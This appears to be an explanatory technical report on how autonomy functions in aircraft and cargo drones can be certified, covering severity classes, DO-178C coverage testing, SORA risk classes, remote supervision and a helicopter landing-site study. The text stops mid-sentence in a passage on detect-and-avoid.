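# Design assurance for autonomy functions in aircraft: evidence for near-term certification

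## What must be shown before an aircraft function may act on its own

An autonomy function is an in-flight task that an aircraft's own systems decide on and carry out without human instruction at the time. Examples include steering around a power line, keeping clear of other aircraft, choosing a place to land, and landing safely after a motor or radio link fails. On a conventional aircraft, a pilot does this work, and regulators trust pilots because they have completed training and passed examinations. When the aircraft does the work itself, its maker must offer another basis for trust that the regulator accepts.

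*Design assurance*, also called "development assurance" in aviation standards, is the set of planned activities that give justified confidence that developers have found and removed the errors in a function's requirements, design and implementation. Makers of autopilots have worked this way for decades. The pressure to extend the method to functions that replace a pilot's judgement comes largely from uncrewed aircraft that fly beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS), where the person responsible cannot see the aircraft and may have no time to step in.

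### Whether the function helps, and whether it works

Suppose a van is parked on the landing spot when a cargo drone arrives, and the operator is forty kilometres away. A function that lets the drone pick another clear patch of ground makes the operation safer, because otherwise the drone can only hover until its battery runs down. But the drone's need for the function doesn't show whether the function will mistake a pond for a lawn.

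*A Near-Term Path to Assured Aerial Autonomy* (Bartlett, Chamberlain and colleagues, 2023) argues that autonomy keeps an uncrewed aircraft safe in a large number of abnormal situations without the operator's help. This makes possible the safety case, the structured argument that the whole operation is acceptably safe. As a separate question, the paper asks how anyone can be assured that the autonomy itself will work as intended. This assurance matters more when an operation relies heavily on a function, because more harm follows if the function goes wrong.

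A comparison with human performance cannot replace assurance, because it needs some estimate of how often the function itself fails, and assurance has to supply that estimate. *Certification challenges for autonomous aircraft systems* (Rivera and Dietrich, 2020) describes a framework based on such a comparison, from the standards body ASTM. An evaluator weighs the safety that a function adds against the available human options, and may favour an imperfect function if overall safety rises. The paper also points out that human pilots vary widely in ability, so there is no single human score for the function to beat.

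### Severity classes and assurance levels

A safety assessment starts with engineers asking what would happen to the aircraft and to people if each function stopped working or worked wrongly, in each phase of flight and in both good and bad conditions. Each such effect is a *failure condition*. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guidance for large transport aeroplanes, sorts failure conditions into five classes by severity and limits how often each may occur. Industry standards add an *assurance level* from A to E, which sets how rigorous the development work must be.

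| Severity | Typical effect | Average probability per flight hour, in order of magnitude | Assurance level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹ or less | A |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a few people other than the flight crew; large loss of safety margin | 10⁻⁷ or less | B |
| Major | Significant loss of safety margin; possible injuries | 10⁻⁵ or less | C |
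| Minor | Slight loss of safety margin; slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ or less, with no calculation required | D |
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E |

Levels A to D follow a chart from the industry guideline ARP4754A, reproduced in *Formal and Practical Elements for the Certification of Machine Learning Systems* (Durand, Dubois and Moss, 2023). Rivera and Dietrich give the entertainment console as an example of Level E.

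The figure of one in a billion is based on historical accident rates and an assumed number of failure conditions. The older European guidance, *AMJ 25.1309*, put the historical risk of a serious accident from operational and airframe-related causes at about one per million flight hours. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, the objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is less than one accident in ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. A typical large aircraft is assumed to have 100 failure conditions that could cause a fatal accident, and dividing the objective among them leaves 10⁻⁹ per hour for each. The 100 is a convention, and an aircraft whose systems make many more decisions on their own might well have more than 100 such conditions.

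With narrow exceptions, the FAA also requires that no single failure, however rare, can cause a catastrophe. An air taxi that relied on one camera and one program to avoid towers would therefore fail this requirement regardless of its calculated failure rate.

All of this applies to transport aeroplanes, for which the FAA standardised its assessment criteria in an August 2024 rule, *System Safety Assessments*. Small aircraft have their own standard, ASTM F3230, *Standard Practice for Safety Assessment of Systems and Equipment in Small Aircraft*. *Workshop on Assurance for Autonomous Systems for Aviation* (Brat, Davies and colleagues, 2016) records that Andrew Lacher of the research organisation MITRE, speaking at a NASA workshop in 2016, described the FAA's practice as a sliding scale from light aircraft up to transports and suggested adapting it for autonomy. The scale depends on more than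 size. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) plans to apply the full 10⁻⁹ limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas.

Drones face different targets again, partly because they have no one aboard. A fault that brings a drone down may kill someone if it happens over a school playground, but over a wheat field it may destroy only the cargo. The severity of a failure condition thus depends on the *concept of operations*, the description of where, when, how and over whom the aircraft will fly, so an operator can reduce the evidence required by changing the route.

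It also follows that the word "autonomous" does not fix an assurance level. Rivera and Dietrich expected current standards to put autonomous systems in the flight-critical class, at Level A, and warned that certifying every one of them to that level would make aircraft too expensive for their intended use. Durand and colleagues, two of whom worked at the autonomous-flight company Xwing, reach a milder result for one function. In their illustrative hazard table, a wrong pitch angle is catastrophic and calls for Level A, but a failure to detect the runway is only major and calls for Level C. The runway detector gets off lightly because it does not move the controls itself, and conventional software monitors and limits what it passes on. (The numbers need care, too. They allow the detector one failure in 10,000 approaches, and with one approach per flight that would meet the FAA's limit for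 a major condition only if flights lasted about ten hours.)

### Random failure and design error

The probabilities in the table suit failures such as worn bearings, corroded connectors and lost receiver signals, because engineers can count how often they happen over enough operating hours. In Inside Unmanned Systems' *Autonomous Operations*, Sanjiv Singh, who co-wrote the 2023 proposal, gives the example of GPS, which fails about once in 10,000 hours from various causes. If two units failed independently at that rate, both would fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But jamming would block both receivers at once, which is why the FAA counts any set of failures as one failure unless the applicant can show that they are independent.

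Software does not wear out, but a design mistake is present in every copy from the first day and takes effect whenever a flight meets the conditions that trigger it. A second computer running the same program will produce the same wrong result at the same moment. The FAA therefore distinguishes a *failure*, in which a part no longer functions as intended, from an *error*, such as a mistake in requirements, design or implementation, which may cause failures.

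Engineers can find such errors in a simple system by testing everything it can do. The FAA regards exhaustive testing of a complex system as impossible or impractical, because nobody can list all the states or run all the tests. It accepts a rigorous development process instead. Developers write down every requirement, check that the requirements are complete and correct, and verify that the design meets them. They do this more rigorously when the possible effects are more severe. The recognised guidelines are ARP4754 for aircraft and systems, DO-178 for software and DO-254 for electronic hardware.

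Level A, then, is not a measured failure rate of one in a billion. The severity of a failure condition determines both the rate demanded of the hardware and the rigour demanded of the developers, but nobody derives one from the other. John Rushby of the research institute SRI offers a way to connect them. In Rushby's *Assurance For Safety Critical IA Systems*, the probability that software survives *n* hours without failing is

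P(survive *n* hours) = *p*ₙ + (1 − *p*ₙ) × (1 − *q*)ⁿ

where *p*ₙ is the probability that the software contains no fault at all, and *q* is the probability that faulty software fails in any given hour. Take a fault that strikes once in ten million hours, in a fleet that will fly a hundred million. The term (1 − *q*)ⁿ comes to about 0.00005, so if the fault is certainly there, the fleet will almost certainly meet it. If scrutiny of the development justifies 99% confidence that no fault exists, the chance of a clean record is at least 99%, however long the fleet flies.

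This explains why paperwork can count as safety evidence. Rushby argues that testing alone, even with high-fidelity simulation, cannot establish such low rates, so some prior belief has to come from the development process. It is harder to say how much belief a given amount of scrutiny justifies. Rushby treats *p*ₙ as a subjective probability, and the formula does not specify what value "Level A" should give it.

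### Automatic, autonomous and learned

An autopilot that holds the altitude a pilot has selected is *automatic* because it carries out a fixed task after the pilot has made the decision. The American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA), in *Autonomous Aerospace Systems Research and Development Priorities* (2025), defines an autonomous system as one that achieves goals within delegated and bounded authority, while operating independently or with limited outside control. A drone that finds a van on its landing spot and goes elsewhere fits this definition. A system that only alerts a remote pilot to the van is not autonomous, because AIAA considers it a decision aid, which informs or recommends but does not act.

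*Learned* means that engineers built the function by training it on examples instead of writing its rules. AIAA states that machine learning is not the only path to autonomy, and that not every AI system is autonomous. At the 2016 NASA workshop, however, NASA researcher Greg Dorais took autonomy to include the ability to identify a risk, manage it and learn from mistakes, which would make learning part of the concept.

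By Singh's account, the autonomy in his company's aircraft uses very little machine learning. To perceive its surroundings, the system mainly divides the space into small boxes and fires a laser 500,000 times a second. A hit is evidence that a box is occupied, a beam passing through is evidence that it is empty, and the system combines this evidence using ordinary statistics. Singh uses machine learning for recognition tasks, such as spotting a distant aircraft that appears as a blip in a camera image or identifying an object near the landing spot as a person. He generally avoids it elsewhere because its reliability is so hard to predict.

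For assurance, whether a function is learned or hand-written matters more than whether it is automatic or autonomous. A hazard analysis examines what happens if a function fails, and the result is the same whichever of those two labels the function has. But DO-178C, the current edition of the software standard, requires developers to trace each requirement to the lines of code that implement it and to the tests that check them. Durand and colleagues explain that developers cannot do this for a learned model because the training process sets millions of parameters automatically, and no engineer can identify the ones that implement a given requirement. This lack of traceability is a bigger problem than unpredictability. Rivera and Dietrich worry about systems whose outputs nobody can predict, but they also report that most developers plan to freeze a learned model before certification. Durand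 and colleagues consider only frozen models, which always give the same output for the same input but still cannot be traced to requirements.

One approach is to treat the model as a closed box and estimate its probability of failure over the conditions in which it will operate, much as engineers qualify hardware. This assigns a failure rate to a design, whereas conventional practice assigns failure rates only to parts that break. Its proponents acknowledge that EASA considers such an estimate necessary but not sufficient.

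### The 2023 proposal

Bartlett and colleagues argue that much of this difficulty can wait. Many of the key autonomy functions, they claim, can be realised in the near term with design approaches that are readily assurable and in some cases certifiable. They consider functions common to many civil BVLOS operations and sort them by the assurance each needs:

- Developers can certify some functions under existing standards.
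- Other functions need *runtime assurance*, in which a trusted monitor watches a less trusted function in flight and hands control to a trusted backup when safety is threatened.
- The remaining functions need statistical evidence that they work.

Sorting the functions divides the question of whether "autonomy" is certifiable, which nobody can answer, into smaller questions that might be answerable. It also keeps the hardest function on the aircraft from delaying all the others. Aerospace America's *Scaling Autonomy* takes the compatible view that rigour should depend on the consequences of failure and the operating domain, regardless of whether a function is labelled "AI".

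The claim that many functions can be assured soon relies on risk mitigations and strategically chosen concepts of operations, so it does not mean that they can be assured for flight anywhere. Before 2023, Andy Thurling of the drone maker AeroVironment had already recommended at the NASA workshop starting with easier settings, namely farmland and high-altitude flight, and working up to package delivery. However, a concept of operations narrow enough to make the evidence easy to produce may also exclude the flights customers want to buy. Careful sorting may not remove another limit, since Neogi, Young and Dill (2022) believe that some increasingly autonomous systems cannot be fully assured in the design phase.

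Singh and Lyle Chamberlain, two of the proposal's four authors, also have a commercial interest in its success. Both co-founded Near Earth Autonomy, where Singh is chief executive and Chamberlain is a board member. The company sells autonomous pilot systems and is taking orders for aircraft that use them. Under one of the payment schemes Singh has described, it would earn a fee for every safe landing. Warwick reports in *Near Earth, AFWerx To Develop Safety Assurance For Autonomy* that the company is also working with AFWERX, the US Air Force's innovation unit, on a reliability standard for autonomous aerial transport. These interests are a reason to test the "near term" claim against evidence from elsewhere. They don't make the argument wrong, and people who have flown such systems know things that outsiders do not.

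A single function may need more than one kind of evidence. For example, a function that relies on a runtime monitor also needs evidence for the monitor, because the monitor is software too.

| Kind of evidence | What it consists of | What it can support | Where it runs out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process records | Requirements, reviews and tests, traced to the code | Confidence that developers removed design errors | Behaviour that nobody can trace to a written requirement |
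| Learning assurance | Records of the data, the training and the trained model's behaviour | Confidence that a learned function works across its stated conditions | Conditions that the data did not cover |
| Runtime protection | A trusted monitor and a trusted backup | Safety when the complex function errs | Dangers that the monitor cannot sense or the backup cannot escape |
| Statistical tests | Simulated and real flights sampled from the stated conditions | An estimated failure rate, with its uncertainty | Very low rates, and cases missing from the sample |
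| Service records | Flight hours, incidents and accidents in real use | Knowledge of failures that tests missed | New designs, changed software and new kinds of operation |

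## Specifying the function and the conditions in which it may be used

Engineers can't test whether a function works until they have specified what it must do and in what conditions. Two industry guidelines describe how to develop that specification. ARP4754B covers the development of aircraft and their systems, and its companion, ARP4761A, covers the safety analysis. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds explanation where engineers may need it to apply ARP4754B.

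### From a concept of operations to requirements

For example, a cargo drone three metres across and weighing less than 25 kilograms might carry spare parts from a depot to farms up to forty kilometres away, flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS). Its concept of operations would give the route, the height, the hours of flight, the weather limits, the number of people living below, and what the remote pilot does when something goes wrong.

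Engineers use this description to list the functions that the aircraft needs. They then identify the failure conditions of each function in a functional hazard assessment. One failure condition might be that the drone leaves its permitted corridor and nobody detects it. The severity of that failure, and therefore the assurance level, depends on what lies beside the corridor.

The engineers next turn each failure condition into safety requirements. "The drone must not leave the corridor" is too vague to build or test. They might instead require the drone to turn back when it crosses an inner line, and its motors to stop within two seconds if it reaches an outer line. They might also require that no single fault can disable both responses.

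In allocation, engineers assign these requirements to particular systems, and then to the hardware and software inside them. The autopilot could handle the turn, and a separate small computer with its own satellite receiver could cut the motors. Before building this, the engineers do a preliminary safety assessment to check whether the arrangement could meet the requirements. Here they would find that jamming would defeat both computers, because both rely on satellite signals. They would then add a requirement for a second source of position, such as motion sensors. Once the design exists, they check it against test results in a final assessment.

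Each step also depends on assumptions, for example that the wind stays below a certain speed or that the camera has enough light. Together, the stated assumptions define the *operational domain*, the conditions within which the maker claims that the function works. A condition is of little use if nobody can tell when the flight no longer meets it, so "enough light for the camera" needs to be defined as a minimum light level, and the aircraft needs a way to measure it in flight.

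### How often the drone may crash

Suppose the operator accepts a limit of one fatality per million flight hours. Suppose also that a crash kills anyone within an area of 10 square metres, and that nobody has shelter. The tolerable crash rate is then

crashes per hour = fatality limit ÷ (people per square metre × lethal area)

Over the farmland, with 50 people per square kilometre, 10 square metres contain 0.0005 people on average, so about one crash in 2,000 kills someone, and the drone is allowed 2 crashes per 1,000 hours. Over the suburb, with 5,000 people per square kilometre, one crash in 20 kills someone, and the drone is allowed only 2 crashes per 100,000 hours, a hundredth of the rate allowed over the farmland.

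Three of the drone's functions will serve as examples from here on. Lidar, which the third one uses, measures distance with laser pulses.

| Function | If it stops working | If it works wrongly | What a tester could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staying inside a boundary | A navigation fault can carry the drone outside | It ends a healthy flight, or lets the drone escape | Whether the drone comes down inside the buffer after each simulated breach |
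| Planning a path around obstacles | The drone must hover or turn back | It steers into a mast or a wire | Whether each path keeps a stated distance from every known obstacle |
| Judging a landing site from camera and lidar | The drone has nowhere to go if it cannot reach its pad | It accepts a pond, or rejects every usable field | Harder to say |

The engineers have to divide the crash allowance among all causes. If they give landing-site judgement a quarter of it, and the drone needs an unplanned landing once every 100 hours, the function is allowed to fail in at most one attempt in 20 over farmland and one in 2,000 over the suburb.

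Even those figures are probably too optimistic, because the arithmetic assumes that crash locations are unrelated to where people are. A landing-site function searches for flat, open ground, which may include a football pitch where people are playing.

### Why "find a safe landing site" is hard to specify

Certification officials have seldom had to define good judgement, because they could assume that a pilot would supply it. In the US Navy, airworthiness officials clear a helicopter as safe for a qualified pilot to fly, and a commanding officer separately decides whether to trust each pilot's decisions when a flight doesn't go to plan. When an autonomy function replaces the pilot, no written requirement covers the judgement that the commanding officer would have assessed.

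In *Generating Certification Evidence for Autonomous Aerial Vehicles Decision-Making*, Costello and Xu tried to write a specification for landing a large helicopter at an unprepared site. They interviewed senior naval officers who qualify pilots and followed junior pilots through training. They then based the specification on SWEEP, a checklist Navy pilots already use (size and slope, wind, elevation, escape route, and power).

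They first arranged the pilot's decisions as a *state machine*, a diagram of the stages an approach can be in and the events that move it from one stage to the next. The aircraft checks its fuel, picks a candidate site, runs the SWEEP checks, plans a route in, and keeps checking until it touches down. If a check fails on the way, it flies the escape route and starts again. If fuel runs low while it is still looking for a site, it flies home. They used a table of every stage and condition to show that the specification assigns exactly one outcome to each situation.

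They then expressed a successful landing as ten propositions, such as "the slope of the landing zone is adequate for the vehicle", and checked the logic with PVS, a program that tests whether each step of a proof follows. The model accepted only one of eleven hypothetical sites, the one that satisfied every proposition. Each of the other ten violated one.

Finally, they reduced the choice of site to eight yes-or-no assessments, with numbers for the Navy's H-60 helicopter:

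- The site must contain a clear circle 75 feet across.
- The ground may slope no more than 5 degrees along the aircraft and 2 degrees across it.
- No obstruction within the circle may hinder a safe landing.
- The headwind must lie between 2 and 20 knots, with less than 5 knots of crosswind.
- The engines must keep 10% of power in reserve.
- The site must lie below 3,000 feet.
- A valid route in must exist.
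- A valid escape route must exist.

Eight such answers can combine in 256 ways, and the protocol permits a landing for only one of them because it requires all eight. Costello and Xu concede that the table may seem trivial, but reviewers can use it as evidence when they decide whether to accept a risk.

It is more useful to certify what the aircraft will not do. Nobody can predict which landing spot the helicopter will choose on an empty football field, but the protocol rules out any spot that fails a check. An official can approve that rule without predicting every decision.

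Four naval commanders with authority to qualify pilots agreed that the assessments would suffice, provided the underlying assumptions were valid. One assumption is that the system can correctly sort obstructions into threats and non-threats, which is a large part of the task's difficulty. Costello and Xu state that their analysis is not a formal verification of the software, and that each top-level assumption becomes a requirement at a lower level.

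Flight data show how much that assumption matters. *Autonomous Flight-Test Data in Support of Safety of Flight Certification*, by Costello, Jewell and Xu, examines 21 flights of a UH-1 helicopter that landed itself using lidar, with a safety pilot on board. The flights took place in 2017 and 2018, before the protocol existed, and the software covered only part of SWEEP. The researchers later judged the records as if the helicopter had been undergoing Navy acceptance tests.

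The helicopter made 33 autonomous landings without a safety problem at a base in Virginia, where the test team set out the obstacles. It also broke off its approach when someone drove a golf cart into the landing zone. On the first of these flights, though, it chose one spot too close to a road and another too close to people on the ground, and the safety pilot had to move the aircraft. Both spots met every written requirement, so the fault lay in the specification.

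The helicopter then went to a Marine Corps exercise in the Californian desert, where it made another 46 autonomous landings. Its software treated any object 11 inches high as an obstacle, including tumbleweed that the rotor wash would have blown away. On its first flight there, it found an acceptable spot in only two of four landing zones. Elsewhere, Marines marked where it should land with sandbags, which it avoided as obstructions. On a water delivery, the safety pilot had to land by hand at a site that the software had ruled out. Costello and colleagues concluded that the Navy would not clear the system for this mission, and all the senior officers they consulted agreed.

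According to the same analysis, none of the helicopter's decisions in the desert would have been unsafe. It failed mainly by rejecting good sites, which mattered little with a pilot aboard. But a cargo drone with four minutes of battery left will crash if it rejects every field. Its specification therefore needs limits on both accepting bad sites and rejecting good ones. For example, a tester could check this requirement: "In daylight, over grass shorter than 20 centimetres, the function accepts a site containing a person, water or a solid object taller than 30 centimetres in no more than one attempt in 2,000, and finds a site in 95% of the areas that contain one."

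A height threshold alone cannot meet both limits. Raising it would let the drone land among shrubs, but also among rocks of the same height, so the function has to recognise what an object is. Mishra and Palanisamy (2023), in *Autonomous Advanced Aerial Mobility*, consider it nearly impossible in practice to write rules for settings this varied, and favour learned functions. Learning may well improve recognition, but someone still has to specify which shrubs count as harmless.

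### How SORA turns risk into required rigour

For drones, many regulators start from the whole operation instead of the individual function, using the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) written by JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. The current edition is 2.5 (JARUS, 2024). EASA's *ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) adopted it in Europe and kept edition 2.0 in force. Finland, however, accepts only 2.5 for new applications from 31 March 2026, according to Traficom's *EASA has published the SORA 2.5 risk assessment methodology*. Australia has its own version, CASA's *AusSORA* (2026). The United States is pursuing a separate rulemaking, Part 108.

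The one-in-a-million limit in the cargo-drone example is SORA's own target for people on the ground. The operator looks up an *intrinsic ground risk class* from 1 to 10, based on the drone's size, its top speed and the most crowded stretch beneath it, so one village under a forty-kilometre route can set the class for the whole route. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025) puts a drone up to three metres across with a top speed of 35 metres per second in class 4 where there are fewer than 50 people per square kilometre, and in class 6 where there are fewer than 5,000. Each class represents roughly a tenfold change in risk, so the two-class gap matches the hundredfold gap in the crash arithmetic. The classes don't convert directly into the illustration's 10-square-metre crash area, because each size column assumes a crash area of its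 own.

The operator can then lower the class with mitigations. How far a mitigation lowers it depends on the mitigation's *robustness*, which is the lower of two grades, one for how much it reduces the risk and one for how certain that reduction is.

| Mitigation | Low robustness | Medium robustness | High robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelter for the people below | −1 | −2 | Not available |
| Operational restrictions, such as flying when fewer people are about | Not available | −1 | −2 |
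| Observation of the ground during flight | −1 | Not available | Not available |
| Softer impact, for example with a parachute | Not available | −1 | −2 |

Even an excellent parachute has low robustness if it is backed only by the operator's declaration, so it receives no credit. Medium assurance normally requires the operator to provide supporting evidence, and high assurance requires the authority, or a body it designates, to verify the claim.

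Over the suburb, our cargo drone could earn one point for a parachute of medium robustness and another for shelter, if most people below are indoors and the drone is unlikely to break through a roof. Its class would drop from 6 to 4, the same as over farmland with no mitigation, without any improvement in its autonomy functions. These mitigations are legitimate ways to protect people, but they mean that a low final class is little evidence of how well the drone chooses a landing site. The operator would also have to recheck the safety buffer on the ground, because a drone under a parachute drifts with the wind.

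SORA sorts air risk into four classes, from a to d, by how often the drone is likely to meet other aircraft. Height, nearby airports, air traffic control and whether the land below is urban all affect the class. An operator can lower the class before the flight by restricting where or when the drone flies. For the risk that remains, SORA sets performance requirements for detecting another aircraft, deciding what to do, commanding the manoeuvre and carrying it out. The targets are one mid-air collision per 10 million flight hours in mostly uncontrolled airspace, and one per billion where controllers keep aircraft apart. EASA (2023) told a workshop on the draft of edition 2.5 that the air-risk annexes had not changed "due to lack of time".

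The final ground class and the remaining air class together give a *specific assurance and integrity level* (SAIL) from I to VI. The level determines how rigorously the operator must meet 17 safety objectives, which cover design, maintenance, training, human error and bad weather, among other things. It also determines who checks the design:

- At levels I to III, the authority may accept the designer's own statement of compliance.
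- At level IV, EASA itself must issue a design verification report.
- At levels V and VI, the drone needs a type certificate, the formal design approval that conventional aircraft hold.

The boundary function has separate requirements because a drone that flies away can reach people not counted in the ground class. SORA sets low, medium or high requirements for *containment* according to the land next to the route, including whether a crowd gathers outdoors within a kilometre of its edge. If the operator claims high containment, EASA wants its own verification report for that function even when the operation has a low SAIL. A quiet farm route beside a festival ground might therefore need very strong evidence for the boundary function but fairly ordinary evidence for the rest of the drone.

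Much of this work already exists for the easier version of the cargo flight. Unmanned Airspace reports that JARUS has released a completed assessment for drones flying beyond visual line of sight (BVLOS) in uncontrolled airspace, over areas with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre. It covers drones up to three metres across and under 25 kilograms.

UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* assumes that an application using the British version meets the safety target, so a SAIL is still not a measured crash rate. The regulator is working with JARUS to update the accident data and validate the reasoning behind that assumption. The SAIL also applies to the whole operation and does not specify which errors the landing-site function may make, so the hazard assessment still has to supply those requirements.

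### The remote human as a safety measure

Under SORA, an operation is "in control" while the remote crew can manage the situation without putting anyone in immediate danger. Whether a person can do this depends on how quickly the danger develops. At 35 metres per second, the cargo drone covers 350 metres in ten seconds. A pilot who needs that long to notice an alarm, understand the situation and respond cannot keep the drone from hitting a mast 200 metres ahead. But the same pilot could easily route it around a storm twenty minutes away.

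The radio link may also fail. When this happens, the Navy's MQ-8 Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, flies to a point chosen before take-off and lands. Costello and Xu note that it does not assess the landing point when it arrives. This is safe only if somebody has kept the point clear, and the van in the previous section shows how easily a landing spot can be blocked. A remote pilot therefore cannot be the backup for anything the drone must do after it loses the link. For the cargo drone, that includes all three example functions.

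Operators also want one person to supervise several aircraft, because paying one pilot per drone costs too much. Vajda and Maris (2021), in *A Systematic Approach to Developing Paths Towards Airborne Vehicle Autonomy*, note that US rules make the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and expect that aircraft without pilots will need a new way of assigning responsibility. If one person supervises 20 drones and each needs three minutes of help once every ten hours, that person is busy for six minutes in every hour. Roughly one call in ten then arrives while they are already helping another drone. This estimate assumes that the calls are independent, but a thunderstorm or a network failure could make all 20 drones need help at once, and the average would then be of no use to the operator.

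There is little direct evidence that people take over in time. In the UH-1 flights, the safety pilot took over successfully several times. But this was a trained test pilot, sitting in the aircraft with a view of the ground and watching a single machine whose decisions the flight was meant to test. Someone at a desk in the fourth hour of a shift, monitoring a dozen drones over a delayed link, has none of these advantages. An operator that wants credit for a remote pilot would need trials with its own crews and equipment, using unannounced failures.

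### Whether a narrow domain avoids the hard problem

The 2023 proposal by Bartlett and colleagues relies on choosing concepts of operations that make assurance easier. A critic could reply that this only hides the difficulty. If the cargo drone may land only on surveyed pads in daylight, its maker has removed the need for judgement without showing that the drone can exercise it. The UH-1 flights partly support this objection, since the helicopter did well in prepared fields and then struggled with desert scrub.

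However, waiting for a complete solution is also a problem. Vajda and Maris observe that regulators rely heavily on service history when they certify aircraft, and a new kind of aircraft has none until it has flown extensively. They propose adding automation in increments that existing rules can support. They apply this approach to four cases, from cargo flights between cities to dense air-taxi traffic, and conclude that autonomy is attainable in the medium term for particular uses.

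How well this works depends on whether evidence from one stage applies to the next. EASA, for example, says that operations needing a SORA assessment cannot automatically take credit for safety data from the many drones flying in its more lightly regulated "open" category. The target also becomes stricter, so a clean record long enough to meet the farmland limit may be far too short for the suburban one.

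The staged approach looks sound for the cargo drone's boundary function. Motors, wind and position sensors behave much the same over a field as over a housing estate, although tall buildings can block satellite signals. The approach is less certain for path planning, because the suburb has more wires. For landing-site judgement, a thousand good decisions about pasture provide very little evidence about driveways. The operator could still gather relevant evidence early by letting the function choose a site on every suburban flight while the drone lands on its surveyed pad, so that no landing depends on the choice. Human reviewers could then compare each choice with what was on the ground.

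## Functions that existing software standards can certify

Staying inside a boundary is the easiest of the cargo drone's three functions to certify, because engineers can write down in advance everything the function has to do. Its developers can follow the software standard DO-178C, which RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe publish jointly. EUROCAE calls its edition ED-12C.

### What DO-178C requires

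DO-178C sets *objectives* that the development process must meet and describes activities that can meet them. In *Efficient verification through the DO-178C life cycle*, Rapita Systems, which sells software-testing tools, counts 71 objectives, 43 of which concern verification.

Developers start from the safety requirements that the aircraft's engineers have assigned to the software. They turn these into high-level requirements, which describe what the software must do, and then into low-level requirements, which are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code without further explanation. They also trace each requirement to the code, so that anyone can follow the links down to find requirements that were never implemented, or up to find code that no requirement calls for.

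Reviewers compare each document with the one above it. Testers derive their tests from the requirements, because tests based on the code would only confirm what the programmer wrote, including any mistakes. *Structural coverage* analysis then measures which parts of the code those tests exercised. If some of the code has not run, testers can add requirements-based tests, as Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* explains. If no requirement calls for that code, either a requirement is missing or the code shouldn't be there.

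| Level | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Structural coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 71 | 33 | Statement, decision and MC/DC |
| B | 69 | 21 | Statement and decision |
| C | 62 | 8 | Statement |
| D | 26 | 5 | None |
| E | 0 | 0 | None |

According to Rapita Systems' counts, going from Level C to Level A adds only nine objectives, but the number that someone other than the author must verify rises from 8 to 33.

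The tests must also exercise the code more thoroughly. Statement coverage means every statement has run. Decision coverage means every yes-or-no decision has had both outcomes. *Modified condition/decision coverage* (MC/DC) means the tests show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself.

### One requirement of the boundary function

Suppose a festival ground beside the route leads the engineers to put the drone's motor cut-off at Level A. The records for one requirement might look like this:

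| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Safety requirement | The motors stop within two seconds of the drone reaching the outer line. |
| High-level requirement | The software reads the position ten times a second and cuts motor power when five readings in a row lie on or beyond the outer line. |
| Low-level requirement | After each reading, add one to `outside` if the position is on or beyond the line; otherwise set it to zero. Cut power if the function is armed and `outside` is at least 5. |
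| Code | `if armed and (outside >= 5 or lost >= 20): cut_power()` |
| Test | Replay a flight that crosses the line. Power stays on at the fourth outside reading and goes off at the fifth. |
| Coverage result | Every line ran, but no test shows what `lost >= 20` does. |

The software waits for five readings so that one wrong position reading can't bring down a healthy drone. The fifth reading arrives at most half a second after the crossing, which leaves a second and a half for the power switch to open and the propellers to stop.

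The coverage result exposes a problem. The programmer worried about losing the satellite signal and added a condition that cuts the power after 20 missing readings, but no requirement mentions it. The replayed flight satisfies statement coverage, because it runs every line. It also satisfies decision coverage, because the decision comes out "no" before the crossing and "yes" after it. Only MC/DC reveals the gap, because it needs four tests:

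| Test | Armed | Outside the line | Position lost | Power cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the function is armed, tests 1 and 3 only in whether the drone is outside, and tests 3 and 4 only in whether its position is lost. No requirement covers test 4, and a reviewer who traces the code back to its requirements should find the same gap. The team then has to delete the lost-position condition or write a requirement for it. A new requirement goes back to the safety engineers, because the condition could stop the motors of a healthy drone that loses its position while passing under a long bridge.

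The more conditions a decision has, the more tests MC/DC saves compared with testing every combination. *DO-178C Structural Coverage Analysis*, from the tool vendor LDRA, gives an example with six conditions, where MC/DC needs 7 tests instead of 64. LDRA also points out that compilers can add code or change the order in which it runs, so Level A developers must check the compiled program as well as the source code.

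This work gives the developers good evidence that the program meets its requirements. But the records would be just as complete if a surveyor had drawn the outer line 100 metres too far out, or if reflections from a grain silo had shifted every satellite reading. DO-178C starts from the requirements assigned to the software, so someone else has to establish that they suit the place where the drone will fly. The UH-1 helicopter had the same problem when it chose a spot too close to a road.

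### Formal proof as evidence

DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C, lets developers use mathematical proof in place of some reviews and tests. The notation must have an exact meaning, the method must never report a property as true when it might be false, and developers must state and justify every assumption. They must still test the software on the actual flight computer, because a proof about a program can't reveal a faulty processor.

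Proof is attractive for detect and avoid, the function that keeps an aircraft clear of others without relying on a pilot to see them. Six numbers describe the position and velocity of one aircraft relative to another. Testing ten values of each would take a million tests and still miss the values in between, whereas a theorem can cover them all.

NASA has applied this approach to a set of algorithms called DAIDALUS. The software receives the positions and velocities of the drone and the aircraft around it, predicts whether any of those aircraft will come too close, and shows the remote pilot which headings, speeds and climb rates to avoid (Muñoz, Narkawicz and colleagues, *DAIDALUS*, 2015). RTCA includes it as the reference implementation in DO-365, its detect-and-avoid standard. A manufacturer that used it would still have to certify its own product. The standard is also meant for uncrewed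 aircraft above 55 pounds, and the cargo drone weighs slightly less than that.

"Too close" has an exact definition. With the default settings, two aircraft are no longer *well clear* if their heights differ by 450 feet or less and one of these is also true:

- The horizontal distance *r* between them is 4,000 feet or less.
- They are on course to pass within 4,000 feet of each other, and τ is between 0 and 35 seconds.

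Here τ approximates the time until they are closest:

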